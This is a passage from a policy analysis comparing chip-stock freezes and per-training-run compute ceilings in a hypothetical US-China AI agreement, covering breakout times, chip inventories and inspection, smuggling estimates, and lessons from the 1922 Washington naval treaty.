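Controls on chipmaking equipment would still matter under any cap, because they affect how fast China could expand after the agreement ended. A freeze on chips doesn't stop a country from building factories, and during a freeze China could subsidise memory and processor plants that had few AI customers. Phillips-Robins wants Washington to press for a complete ban on sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which ASML makes and current rules keep from only some Chinese companies. If the United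 States gave up such controls in exchange for a freeze, it could face a much stronger Chinese chip industry when the freeze expired.

### How long the freeze lasts

If growth rates stay constant, a freeze helps the country that would have grown more slowly more with each year it lasts. Without a freeze, if China's chip stock doubles annually, the ratio of US to Chinese chips reaches 11 to 1 after one year and 22 to 1 after four. If China's stock quadruples annually, the ratio falls to 5.6 to 1 after one year and 1.4 to 1 after four, and China overtakes the United States during the fifth year.

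But growth is unlikely to be constant. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei's annual output could grow about fourfold a year, from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to 12 to 18 million in 2030. A two-year freeze starting in 2027 would cover the years when China has the least to lose and the United States the most, but a freeze lasting into the 2030s would also cover the years when Chinese production might grow rapidly.

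A long freeze would therefore cost China more than a short one, but it still might not favour the United States. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's in the optimistic scenario for 2030. With Google and other American chip designers included, American additions could still be close to nine times China's. Beijing might be more hopeful about China's chip industry than Epoch AI is, and would then want a short freeze or a Chinese limit that rose over time.

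### Growth under a per-run ceiling

The same test applies to a ceiling on single training runs. In the table, the largest runs start at 10^27 FLOP for the United States and 10^26 for China, as in the standing example. American runs grow fivefold a year, while Chinese runs either grow as fast or double each year, as in the slower case for China's chips. The waiting time is how long the ceiling holds back American labs before Chinese labs reach it.

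| Ceiling (FLOP) | United States reaches it | China reaches it at fivefold growth | American wait | China reaches it if its runs double | American wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.4 years ago | Now | None | Now | None |
| 10^27 | Now | In 1.4 years | 1.4 years | In 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10^28 | In 1.4 years | In 2.9 years | 1.4 years | In 6.6 years | 5.2 years |

A limit of 10^26 operations per training run would force American labs back to China's level immediately, so they would not have to wait for China to catch up. Under higher limits, they would wait at least 1.4 years. That minimum rises to 1.6 years using McGuire's figure of 4.2-fold annual growth in frontier training runs.

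China could shorten the wait by concentrating its chips, since about a third of its stock in the standing example could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days. Few Chinese sites are large enough to help much on their own. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would take almost a year to complete the same run. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 by early 2028, when the run would still take nearly seven months. Meanwhile, the size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. China could link several sites, but that would take their chips away from other work.

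Suppose a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP lasts two years. Without it, the largest American run would have grown to 2.5×10^28 FLOP, so the ceiling makes it 25 times smaller. The largest Chinese run would have reached 2.5×10^27 FLOP if it grew fivefold each year, so the ceiling makes it 2.5 times smaller. If Chinese runs only doubled each year, the largest would have reached 4×10^26 FLOP and China would lose nothing. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would make the largest American run 250 times smaller and the largest Chinese run 25 times smaller with fivefold growth or 4 times smaller with doubling.

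Faster Chinese growth could make a freeze favour the United States, but it could make a per-run ceiling do so only if China's largest run would otherwise have overtaken America's. A short agreement can be especially one-sided. If a ceiling of 10^27 expired after one year, it would not have slowed the growth of China's runs, but American labs would have given up a fivefold increase in theirs.

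## How quickly each country could break out under each limit

Breakout means leaving an agreement, or secretly violating it, to train a prohibited model. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where a country's breakout time (Iran's, for example) is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that inspectors can use breakout time to decide how often to visit.

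For a training run, the calculation is

breakout time = preparation time + target FLOP ÷ (chips diverted × useful FLOP per chip per day)

A country's breakout reserve is the set of chips it could use for such a run. In the running example, the United States has 9 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, and each chip delivers about 3.5×10^19 useful FLOP a day. Leaving preparation aside, a run of 10^27 FLOP, as large as the biggest American run so far, would take the United States about 3 days with all its chips and China about 29. With a tenth of their chips, they would need 32 and 289 days.

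A country could hardly use all its chips for a secret breakout, because every chatbot and AI agent that runs on them would stop working. The shorter times therefore apply to an open breakout. A secret one would more plausibly use a tenth of the chips, which is still 900,000 in the United States and 100,000 in China.

### What preparation adds

Before a run can start, someone has to take the chips off other work, link them together and get the data and software ready. That might take a month if the chips are already in a cluster built for training. Building a new site takes longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and that the fastest planned for a site drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months. The table adds each of these periods to the time a 10^27 run takes and gives the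 totals in days.

| Preparation | US, all chips | China, all chips | Ratio | US, a tenth | China, a tenth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 29 | 9.0 | 32 | 289 | 9.0 |
| 30 days | 33 | 59 | 1.8 | 62 | 319 | 5.1 |
| 120 days | 123 | 149 | 1.2 | 152 | 409 | 2.7 |
| 365 days | 368 | 394 | 1.1 | 397 | 654 | 1.6 |

Preparation adds the same number of days for both countries, so it leaves the gap in days unchanged but shrinks the ratio of their breakout times. In an open breakout with four months of preparation, having nine times as many chips would make the United States only 1.2 times as fast. The ratio stays larger in a secret breakout because China's training run alone would take most of a year.

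### Breakout times under each limit

The next table shows how many days a secret 10^27 run would take under each limit, using a tenth of each country's chips. The figures for the per-run ceiling after two years assume that American holdings grow 2.5-fold a year and Chinese holdings double each year, which are the growth rates that best fit the evidence.

| Limit | US chips (millions) | Chinese chips (millions) | US run | Chinese run | US run with 120 days' preparation | Chinese run with 120 days' preparation |
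|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run ceiling, at the start | 9 | 1 | 32 | 289 | 152 | 409 |
| Per-run ceiling, after two years | 56 | 4 | 5 | 72 | 125 | 192 |
| Freeze, at any time | 9 | 1 | 32 | 289 | 152 | 409 |
| Each country gives up half its chips | 4.5 | 0.5 | 64 | 579 | 184 | 699 |
| Each country gives up 500,000 chips | 8.5 | 0.5 | 34 | 579 | 154 | 699 |
| 5 to 3 split of 8 million | 5 | 3 | 58 | 96 | 178 | 216 |
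| Common ceiling of 3 million, once China fills it | 3 | 3 | 96 | 96 | 216 | 216 |

A per-run ceiling lets both countries keep adding chips that they could use to break out. After two years, China could complete the prohibited run in a quarter of the time it originally needed, and the United States in about a sixth of its own original time. A freeze on chip holdings stops this growth and keeps the ratio between the two countries' stocks at 9 to 1. Halving both stocks doubles the time each country needs for the run.

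A common ceiling on chip holdings eventually makes the two countries' run times equal, tripling America's and cutting China's by two thirds. America's run time lengthens as soon as its surplus chips are gone, but China's shortens only as it acquires more chips. If China's stock doubled each year, its run time would fall to about 145 days after one year and to 96 days after about 19 months, when its stock reached the ceiling. Until then, the United States would have more time to respond to a Chinese breakout than China would have to respond to an American one.

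### Time to detect and respond

Neither government would gain much from being nine times as fast if both could finish before anyone reacted. Each country's breakout time has to be longer than the time the other needs to detect the violation and respond. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's stock.

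Suppose detection and response together take 180 days, and each country needs 120 days to prepare a secret run. Under a freeze, a Chinese run would take 409 days including preparation, so the United States could stop it, but an American run would take only 152 days, too short for China to stop. Halving both stocks would lengthen the American run to 184 days, just long enough for China to respond. Under the common ceiling, each country could stop the other with 36 days to spare. If detection and response took 250 days, neither could stop the other under the common ceiling, but the United States could still stop China under a freeze or a halving.

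The ratio matters when the time needed to detect and respond to cheating falls between the two countries' breakout times, because only one country could then cheat successfully. Under the freeze, that range is 152 to 409 days. If inspectors and governments could act within 100 days, every limit in the table would protect both countries, and Beijing would have much less reason to object to a 9 to 1 ratio on these grounds.

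*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same test to an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both pause. The follower starts six months behind, and computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it waited a year before resuming, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would therefore find it before the follower caught up if work resumed at the start, but not if it resumed a year later.

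These times are much longer than 29 days because the model includes all the research needed to catch up. A country that already knew how to build the AI system would only need to complete the training run. But in the model, catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because computing power grows. A freeze would stop that growth, while a per-run ceiling would allow it to continue.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring it takes to make cheating unattractive:

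monitoring needed = ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ response window

B is the value to a country of an unanswered breakout, C is the value of continued cooperation, and R is the value of an open race. The response window is the time the other country has to act. Gan's illustrative values of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 for B, C and R give a logarithm of 0.383. If the window is 12 months, cheating is no better than complying once the monitoring system has about a 32% chance of catching a violation in time. About 68% of attempts would still succeed, so a government that feared even one successful breakout would want far more monitoring.

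Cooperation also has to be worth the cost of monitoring. In the main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile for both countries when the window drops below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, this would happen after 11 months.

This counts against a common ceiling. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never agree at the original price of monitoring, but they could at half that price. The dates depend on payoffs for which Gan says there is no evidence, so they aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable, because a follower with more chips would catch up sooner on any reasonable assumptions.

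### Who could answer a breakout by racing

One response to a secret run is to start a run of one's own. A violator trying to stay hidden can use only some of its chips, while the country that discovers the violation can openly use all of them. The latest it can start and still finish at the same time is

latest start = violator's run time − responder's run time

The table shows the result for a secret 10^27 run on a tenth of the violator's chips, in days after the run begins. It assumes the responder has already prepared.

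| Limit | Latest US start after a Chinese breakout | Latest Chinese start after a US breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, or per-run ceiling at the start | 286 | 3 |
| Per-run ceiling, after two years | 72 | Too late from the first day |
| Each country gives up half its chips | 572 | 6 |
| Each country gives up 500,000 chips | 575 | Too late from the first day |
| 5 to 3 split of 8 million | 91 | 48 |
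| Common ceiling of 3 million, once China fills it | 87 | 87 |

If the United States held nine times as many chips as China, it would have more than nine months to notice a Chinese run and start its own, while China would have three days to respond to a US run. China couldn't keep up with a run that used more than a ninth of US chips, even if it knew about the run from the beginning. Halving both countries' stocks would double both breakout times but barely improve China's position, because China's response would also take twice as long.

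If the responding country needed 30 days to get its chips ready after discovering the run, the United States would still have 256 days under a freeze, but China would already be too late. China would therefore want to keep a large cluster permanently ready, which the United States might well see as preparation for a breakout.

A threat to answer a violation by racing may not be credible. If governments signed the agreement because they thought a race could be catastrophic, they might prefer to let the violation stand. When Gan assumes a race has about an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume development. Its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

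Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe another response, sabotaging a rival's attempt to dominate AI. The options range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and a country doesn't need chips of its own to destroy a rival's. Sabotage therefore matters more to China, which can't answer an American breakout by racing. But it carries a risk of war that a training run doesn't, and China would still have to act within the American breakout time.

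### What a country that is behind could gain

China could threaten a breakout even though the United States could always finish the same run sooner. With a month's preparation and all its chips, China could complete a run as large as the biggest American one in about two months. It could use this threat to discourage the United States from breaking the agreement, or to demand better terms when the agreement came up for renewal.

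The same 10^27 FLOP run would also be a bigger advance for China than for the United States. In the standing example, China's largest run so far is 10^26 FLOP, and a run ten times that size would take it 29 days with all its chips. The United States has already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, so a tenfold increase would require 10^28 FLOP, which would take it 32 days. Measured by the time each country needs for a run ten times its own largest, the two are almost equally close to a breakout.

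To get well ahead of America's existing models, China would need a 10^28 FLOP training run. That would take 289 days with all its chips, leaving plenty of time for a response. A quick breakout would therefore mainly help China catch up, while it would help the United States extend its lead.

Even if China caught up during a pause, it might not win a longer race. If Gan's follower broke out at the start of a three-year pause and nobody responded, it would overtake the paused leader. But once ahead, it could no longer learn from the leader, and its own research would run at about 13% of the leader's speed. After the pause, the leader would restart and still be the first to build AI that surpassed human experts in every field. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example in a military crisis. A government that considered this possible would have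 reason to fear a breakout by a country with far fewer chips.

### Whether China could pool its chips more easily

A country's total chip holdings are a poor guide to its breakout time if it can't pool them. Parrack lists several objections to relying on the American compute advantage, including that China might pool its chips while the United States couldn't. American chips belong to competing companies, and Beijing has more power than Washington to make its companies cooperate.

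On the figures for the end of 2025, China could complete a 10^27 run in about 16 days if it pooled all its chips. OpenAI, the largest American lab, could do so in about 17 days with its own chips alone.

The objection is stronger for ordinary competition than for a breakout. A government that has decided to break a treaty can also order or pay its companies to combine their chips. It may not need to, since 17 days is already shorter than most plausible preparation times. Without combining chips, the United States would lose the ability to finish much sooner than China, which matters mostly if it wants to respond to a Chinese breakout by racing.

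CSIS argues that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals, and that China could match leading American runs without matching America's total stock of chips. It believes China had enough chips for a cluster of about 100,000 and might keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 to 500,000. One reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models.

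CSIS also expects that, if current trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, which would put such runs out of reach for a country with China's holdings. An agreement that stopped training runs from growing would keep the leading models at a size China could match whenever it chose to break out. In this respect, a per-run ceiling preserves China's ability to threaten a breakout.

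Bringing the chips together physically is harder for China, which would have to link about a dozen data centres like Huawei's at Horinger to use 1 million chips. Amazon's largest known site could complete a 10^27 run alone in 41 days. When China's largest clusters were about a third the size of America's, SemiAnalysis wrote that a concentrated effort could give China the world's largest cluster in less than a year.

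The two countries may need different amounts of time to prepare. If the United States needed a month and China a year, an open breakout would take 33 days in the United States and 394 in China. That ratio of 12 to 1 is higher than the ratio of their chip stocks. China also has several kinds of chips, and about half of its chips are made in China. Engineers usually train a model on one kind. If China could use only half its stock, the run itself would take 58 days instead of 29. The American stock is mixed too, but the United States could do the run with any one of its main kinds.

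Negotiators could lengthen the preparation a breakout requires by limiting the size of clusters. *A Narrow Path* proposes banning clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, which would divide each country's chips into groups equivalent to at most about 10,000 H100s. A violator would then have to connect many groups before starting, or train across slow links. This rule would give each side more warning without taking chips from either, and it fits a low per-run ceiling well because permitted runs wouldn't need bigger clusters.

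### Existing models and better algorithms

A violator could start from an existing model. Continuing to train a 10^26 FLOP model until its total reached 10^27 would save only a tenth of the compute. But a large amount of reinforcement learning on an existing model might produce a dangerous system with much less compute. If 10^26 FLOP of such training were enough, a tenth of China's chips could complete it in 29 days and a tenth of America's in 3. The United States would also start with a better model. China could make up for that by stealing one, and if the stolen model were already dangerous enough, China wouldn't need a training run.

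Better algorithms shorten every breakout. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1×10^26 after two years. Under a freeze, China's secret run would then take 32 days instead of 289, and the American run would take less than 4 days instead of 32. Under a per-run ceiling, both countries would also have more chips, so China would need 8 days and the United States less than one. Almost all of the breakout time in both countries would then be preparation, so inspectors would have to catch the preparation.

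A sudden advance would be worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during a freeze would cut China's breakout time from 289 days to 40. Nuclear inspectors can set a schedule because uranium enrichment is fairly predictable, but AI Frontiers points out that AI may improve unpredictably, so an inspection schedule that was adequate one month could be useless the next.

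A far more efficient algorithm could make chip holdings almost irrelevant, and neither a per-run ceiling nor a stock cap would then do much to prevent a breakout. In an online discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, one participant considers a scheme in which American and Chinese officials would work in each other's labs. If someone in those labs discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little computing, both governments would know, and each could use it without the other noticing.

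### Monitoring chips or decommissioning them

Getting rid of the chips is the surest way to lengthen breakout times. Scher and colleagues considered this, and acknowledge that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short for other countries to intervene. In the running example, a tenth of China's chips would pass Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and a tenth of America's would pass it in about 46 minutes. If countries decommissioned both their chips and the supply chain that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

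Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, because they want people to keep benefiting from existing AI models and think a more permissive agreement has a better chance politically. They are optimistic that strong verification, with governments willing to enforce it, would stop a violator even though the chips existed. Their draft also makes it hard to break out by withdrawing legally, since a country would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its chip clusters. Finke recommends only 4 months' notice, partly because governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't easily leave.

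Decommissioning would cost the United States far more than China. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, American owners would lose about $225 billion worth of chips and Chinese owners $25 billion. The United States would also lose its advantage in deployment and its larger breakout reserve. China could use the smaller reserve it would lose mainly to catch up.

Eliminating existing chips would achieve little if the factories kept running. At 2026 rates, Nvidia's suppliers make enough chips for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP in about 5 days, while Chinese companies take about 106 days. If the factories were gone too, which country could break out faster would depend on which could rebuild them first. The United States now relies heavily on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and China has spent years trying to replace foreign suppliers, so America's current lead in chips might not give it a lead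 in rebuilding.

Hidden chips would also be more dangerous in a world without declared ones. A secret stock of 100,000 chips is about 1% of the two countries' holdings in the running example. After decommissioning, it might be the largest in the world, and no rival could respond by racing. That stock would take 289 days to complete a 10^27 run. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the same run in 44 days if China gathered them all in secret.

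Under some proposals, countries would keep their chips but other countries could disable them. Finke describes one in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop a violator by withholding the keys. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the United States and China deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". If the keys worked quickly, having nine times as many declared chips would no longer make a breakout faster, because the other country could switch them all off. China would gain the effective response it lacks under an ordinary freeze. Finke doesn't assume that such controls will be available, and any chips outside them would still give their owner a breakout reserve.

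## What inspectors must see, and how errors fall on each country

A country's real breakout time depends on chips its rival may not know about and on work its rival can't see. A cap on national chip holdings mainly requires inspectors to know how many chips exist and where they are. A limit on single training runs also requires them to know what the chips are doing, information that companies and governments guard much more closely.

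### Counting chips and checking their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats these as two separate tasks. To locate chips, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately if governments let them in. Chips could eventually report their own locations, but designers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

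A stock cap needs little beyond this count. Inspectors would also have to know each chip's model to work out its performance, and they might need to know who owns it, depending on the counting rules. They wouldn't need to see any code, data or AI models.

To check a per-run ceiling, inspectors also need a log of what each data centre's chips have done. They could verify part of it by repeating some of the work on computers that both governments trust. They would then check that the total unaccounted chip time is too little for a prohibited run. This works only if the list of chips is complete, because an undeclared chip has no log. A per-run ceiling therefore requires the same chip inventory, tracking of new chips and search for undeclared ones as a stock cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes all three, although it doesn't cap national holdings.

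The amount of chip time that can safely go unexplained depends on how many chips a country has:

largest unexplained share = ceiling ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per chip per day × days)

The table applies this to the standing example over 90 days.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 3.5% | 32% |
| 10^26 | 0.35% | 3.2% |
| 10^24 | 0.0035% | 0.032% |

To rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of American chip time but only about 97% of China's. The same ceiling would therefore require much more thorough inspection in the United States. The requirement would also get stricter as American holdings grew, while a freeze on holdings would keep it constant. In practice, inspectors could accept somewhat larger gaps, because a developer can't easily combine spare minutes on scattered chips into one run.

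Scher and Thiergart suggest making this harder by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre, which is enough for answering users but not for training a large model. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code. A group of 128 H100s could complete about 4×10^23 FLOP in 90 days, so the method suits a ceiling of 10^24. A ceiling of 10^26 would have to allow groups of about 32,000 chips for permitted runs of that length, and the method would then restrict training much less.

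In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires special hardware in each data centre and a shared facility that can check work without revealing it. Until such tools exist, inspectors would need more direct access. Scher and colleagues would give them continuing physical access to the chips at first, and accept that this could leak sensitive information. A stock cap could start sooner, with less risk of such leaks.

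### How many chips outsiders can find

An inventory would start from incomplete public estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide in July 2026. Of these, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company and attributed 1.12 million to China, but it had identified the facilities housing only 15%.

The total agrees with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That estimate followed an April correction in which Epoch AI removed about 1 million counted by mistake, according to its *Changelog* (2026). But if chips take three months to install, only about 16 million were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or awaiting power, so inspectors who visited only working data centres would have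 missed them.

The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 2.5 million of about 15 million H100-equivalents, at 13 sites, all in the United States. Measured against 20.2 million, those sites held 12%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the same database estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (range 30% to 79%). Most of the sites are still American.

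The 15.7 million described as "traced" is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates explains that it divides chip sales among buyers using company accounts and analysts' reports, without following individual chips to a building. The figure also matches the combined holdings of just seven American companies. The five largest owners have about 14.3 million, the cloud company CoreWeave about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000.

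China's 1.12 million, by contrast, has no breakdown by company. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. So inspectors can get a fair idea from the public record of whom to visit in the United States, but not in China.

### Where detection fails first

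Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first job to fail as violations require less computing.

Large data centres are easy to spot because they need a lot of power and cooling. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This works in China too, where Epoch AI partly used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Smaller data centres look more like other buildings, and there are far more possible sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

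The 10,000-chip limit is approximate, since it comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Better algorithms would push more violations below the limit. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP now takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, achieving the same result in 90 days would take under 11,000 after one year. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the chips needed would fall from 320,000 to about 12,000 after three years.

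Satellites are little help in enforcing the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, because about 320 chips could reach it in 90 days. Their draft instead relies on monitoring every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

Small inspection errors matter less under a stock cap than under a per-run ceiling. If inspectors missed 1,000 chips in China, their estimate of its holdings in the standing example would be off by 0.1%. Those chips could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, but would need 78 years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27. The level of a per-run ceiling therefore matters a great deal for inspection.

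Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. A hidden stock would shrink as its chips wore out. But if efficiency tripled each year, the shrinking stock would still become more useful overall.

### What undeclared chips are worth to each country

Suppose one country has 100,000 undeclared chips. In the standing example, that would be about 1% of American holdings or 10% of Chinese holdings, but the chips could do the same amount of secret training in either country. The next table adds different numbers of undeclared chips to each country's declared stock in turn.

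| Undeclared chips | Share of US stock | Share of Chinese stock | True ratio if the US has them | True ratio if China has them | Time for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.0 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 | 286 days |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 29 days |
| 660,000 | 7.3% | 66% | 9.7 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4 days |

Under a stock cap, Chinese violations change the compute ratio much more than American ones do, so Washington would have more reason to worry about undeclared chips if it had signed a freeze to preserve its lead. Under a per-run ceiling, the last column matters most, and its values are the same for both countries.

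The last row is close to a real case, since it matches the median estimate of smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips were about 3% of the world's stock but a third of China's. Adding Epoch AI's full range for smuggling to the 1.12 million chips in its records gives China a total of 1.4 million to 2.7 million. American negotiators couldn't use public estimates to tell whether a declaration within that range was honest.

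China would have a similar problem with an American declaration. About a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown, many of them smaller cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million chips worldwide may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If a tenth of those were undeclared American chips, they would add little to the American total but would equal a tenth of China's stock in the example.

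Negotiators would have to decide how large a counting error to accept. If inspectors had to count each country's chips to within 1%, they could miss 90,000 in the United States but only 10,000 in China. The uncounted American chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while the Chinese chips would take more than nine months. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask that the same number of missed chips be allowed in both countries. If that number were 10,000, inspectors would have to count American holdings to within about 0.1% and Chinese holdings to within 1%. Equal security would thus require more thorough inspection in the United States, as it would for chip time under a per-run ceiling.

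Inspectors would have to count the chips on site, because no one could reach that accuracy from outside. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the power used by a site's computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, an error of that size could amount to well over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Whose chips are easier to trace

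Chips made in Taiwan for American companies are easier to trace, at least as far as the first buyer. Nvidia publishes its revenue and some information about its largest customers. Epoch AI assumes that Google and Amazon kept nearly all the chips of their own design that they ordered through 2025, which has made those chips even easier to trace.

Chips are harder to trace after they are resold. Public allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate. But when chips cross borders, investigators can compare the two countries' trade records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove where each shipment went.

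Chips made and used in China leave no customs records, and outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new chips because production depends on a few companies, but the ones they name are all outside China. Their plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into its chip factories or close them.

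With that access, inspectors might find new Chinese chips no harder to track than Nvidia's, since few Chinese factories can make them and most of the chips stay in the country. Past production would remain a problem, because inspectors would have to check old factory records against the chips they found, and a false record could hide a large part of China's stock.

### Whose secrets inspectors would see

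Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which information that proves a country is complying can also make it less secure. Verifying a limit on training runs exposes different secrets than verifying a cap on chip holdings.

American labs would probably reveal more than Chinese labs under a per-run ceiling. They keep their best models and many of their training methods private, while the leading Chinese models are open. An inspector who saw training code, or helped repeat a run, could learn the methods that might otherwise let American labs regain a lead under the ceiling. Chinese labs also have secrets, including their training data and any evidence that they copied American models. But as long as Chinese labs are behind, China has more to gain from seeing American methods.

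Inspectors would also see the work of companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies that serve many other customers, and about half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. To account for more than 99% of American chip time, inspectors would have to check much of this commercial work.

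Military and intelligence agencies would be harder to inspect in both countries. If their chips were exempt from a per-run limit, either government could use them for a run above the limit. Under a cap on chip holdings, inspectors could count those chips without seeing what they were used for, but they would still learn something about a military programme from the number and location of its chips.

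A stock cap would expose more new information about China than about the United States, where much of the equivalent information is already public. China's inventory would show how many chips its factories make, where its main data centres are and how many foreign chips arrived illegally. American officials could use serial numbers to trace smugglers, and anyone planning sabotage could use the data centre locations. To get an honest declaration, Washington might have to promise not to use the inventory to enforce its export controls.

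China would have to reveal its chip inventory under either limit, because enforcing a per-run ceiling also requires an inventory. American labs would have to open their work to inspectors only under the per-run ceiling. This gives Washington a reason to prefer a cap on chip holdings until inspectors can check a training run without learning how it was done. Washington also has a separate reason to prefer the cap, since a freeze on holdings would let the United States keep its larger share of chips.

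## How past treaties limited the size of each weapon and the total

Governments have often limited both the size of each weapon and the total. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 applied these limits to different kinds of warship at different times, so the effects of the two limits can be compared. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also limited the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which are more like AI chips than warships are.

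### Battleships had both limits

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more and bigger battleships. An efficient battleship had once displaced around 10,000 tons, according to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, but HMS Hood, which Britain completed in 1920, displaced 41,200. The Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited every new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also gave each country a total:

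| Country | Total battleship tonnage | Ships of the maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 |

The size limit was the same for every country, as a limit on single training runs would be, while the totals set a ratio between countries, as a cap on national chip holdings would. The combination worked for battleships. The countries abandoned their building programmes, and Hall credits the conference with getting rid of seventy battleships.

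The United States gave up the most future growth. Fanning (1994) points out in *Peace and Disarmament* that it could afford a naval race and the other two could not. Its naval advisers had hoped for 820,000 tons, and Hall thinks continued building would inevitably have put the American fleet ahead of Britain's. The totals therefore held back the country that would have grown fastest, as a freeze on chips would today.

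Japan's admirals objected to the ratio anyway. It limited Japan to 60% of the American total, and many of them wanted 70%. According to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Japanese strategists doubted that a smaller fleet could win the battle both countries were planning for. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on naval bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, which would leave an American fleet that crossed the ocean without a well-equipped base near Japan. If China accepted a smaller total of chips, it would probably also want compensation, such as a right to buy replacements.

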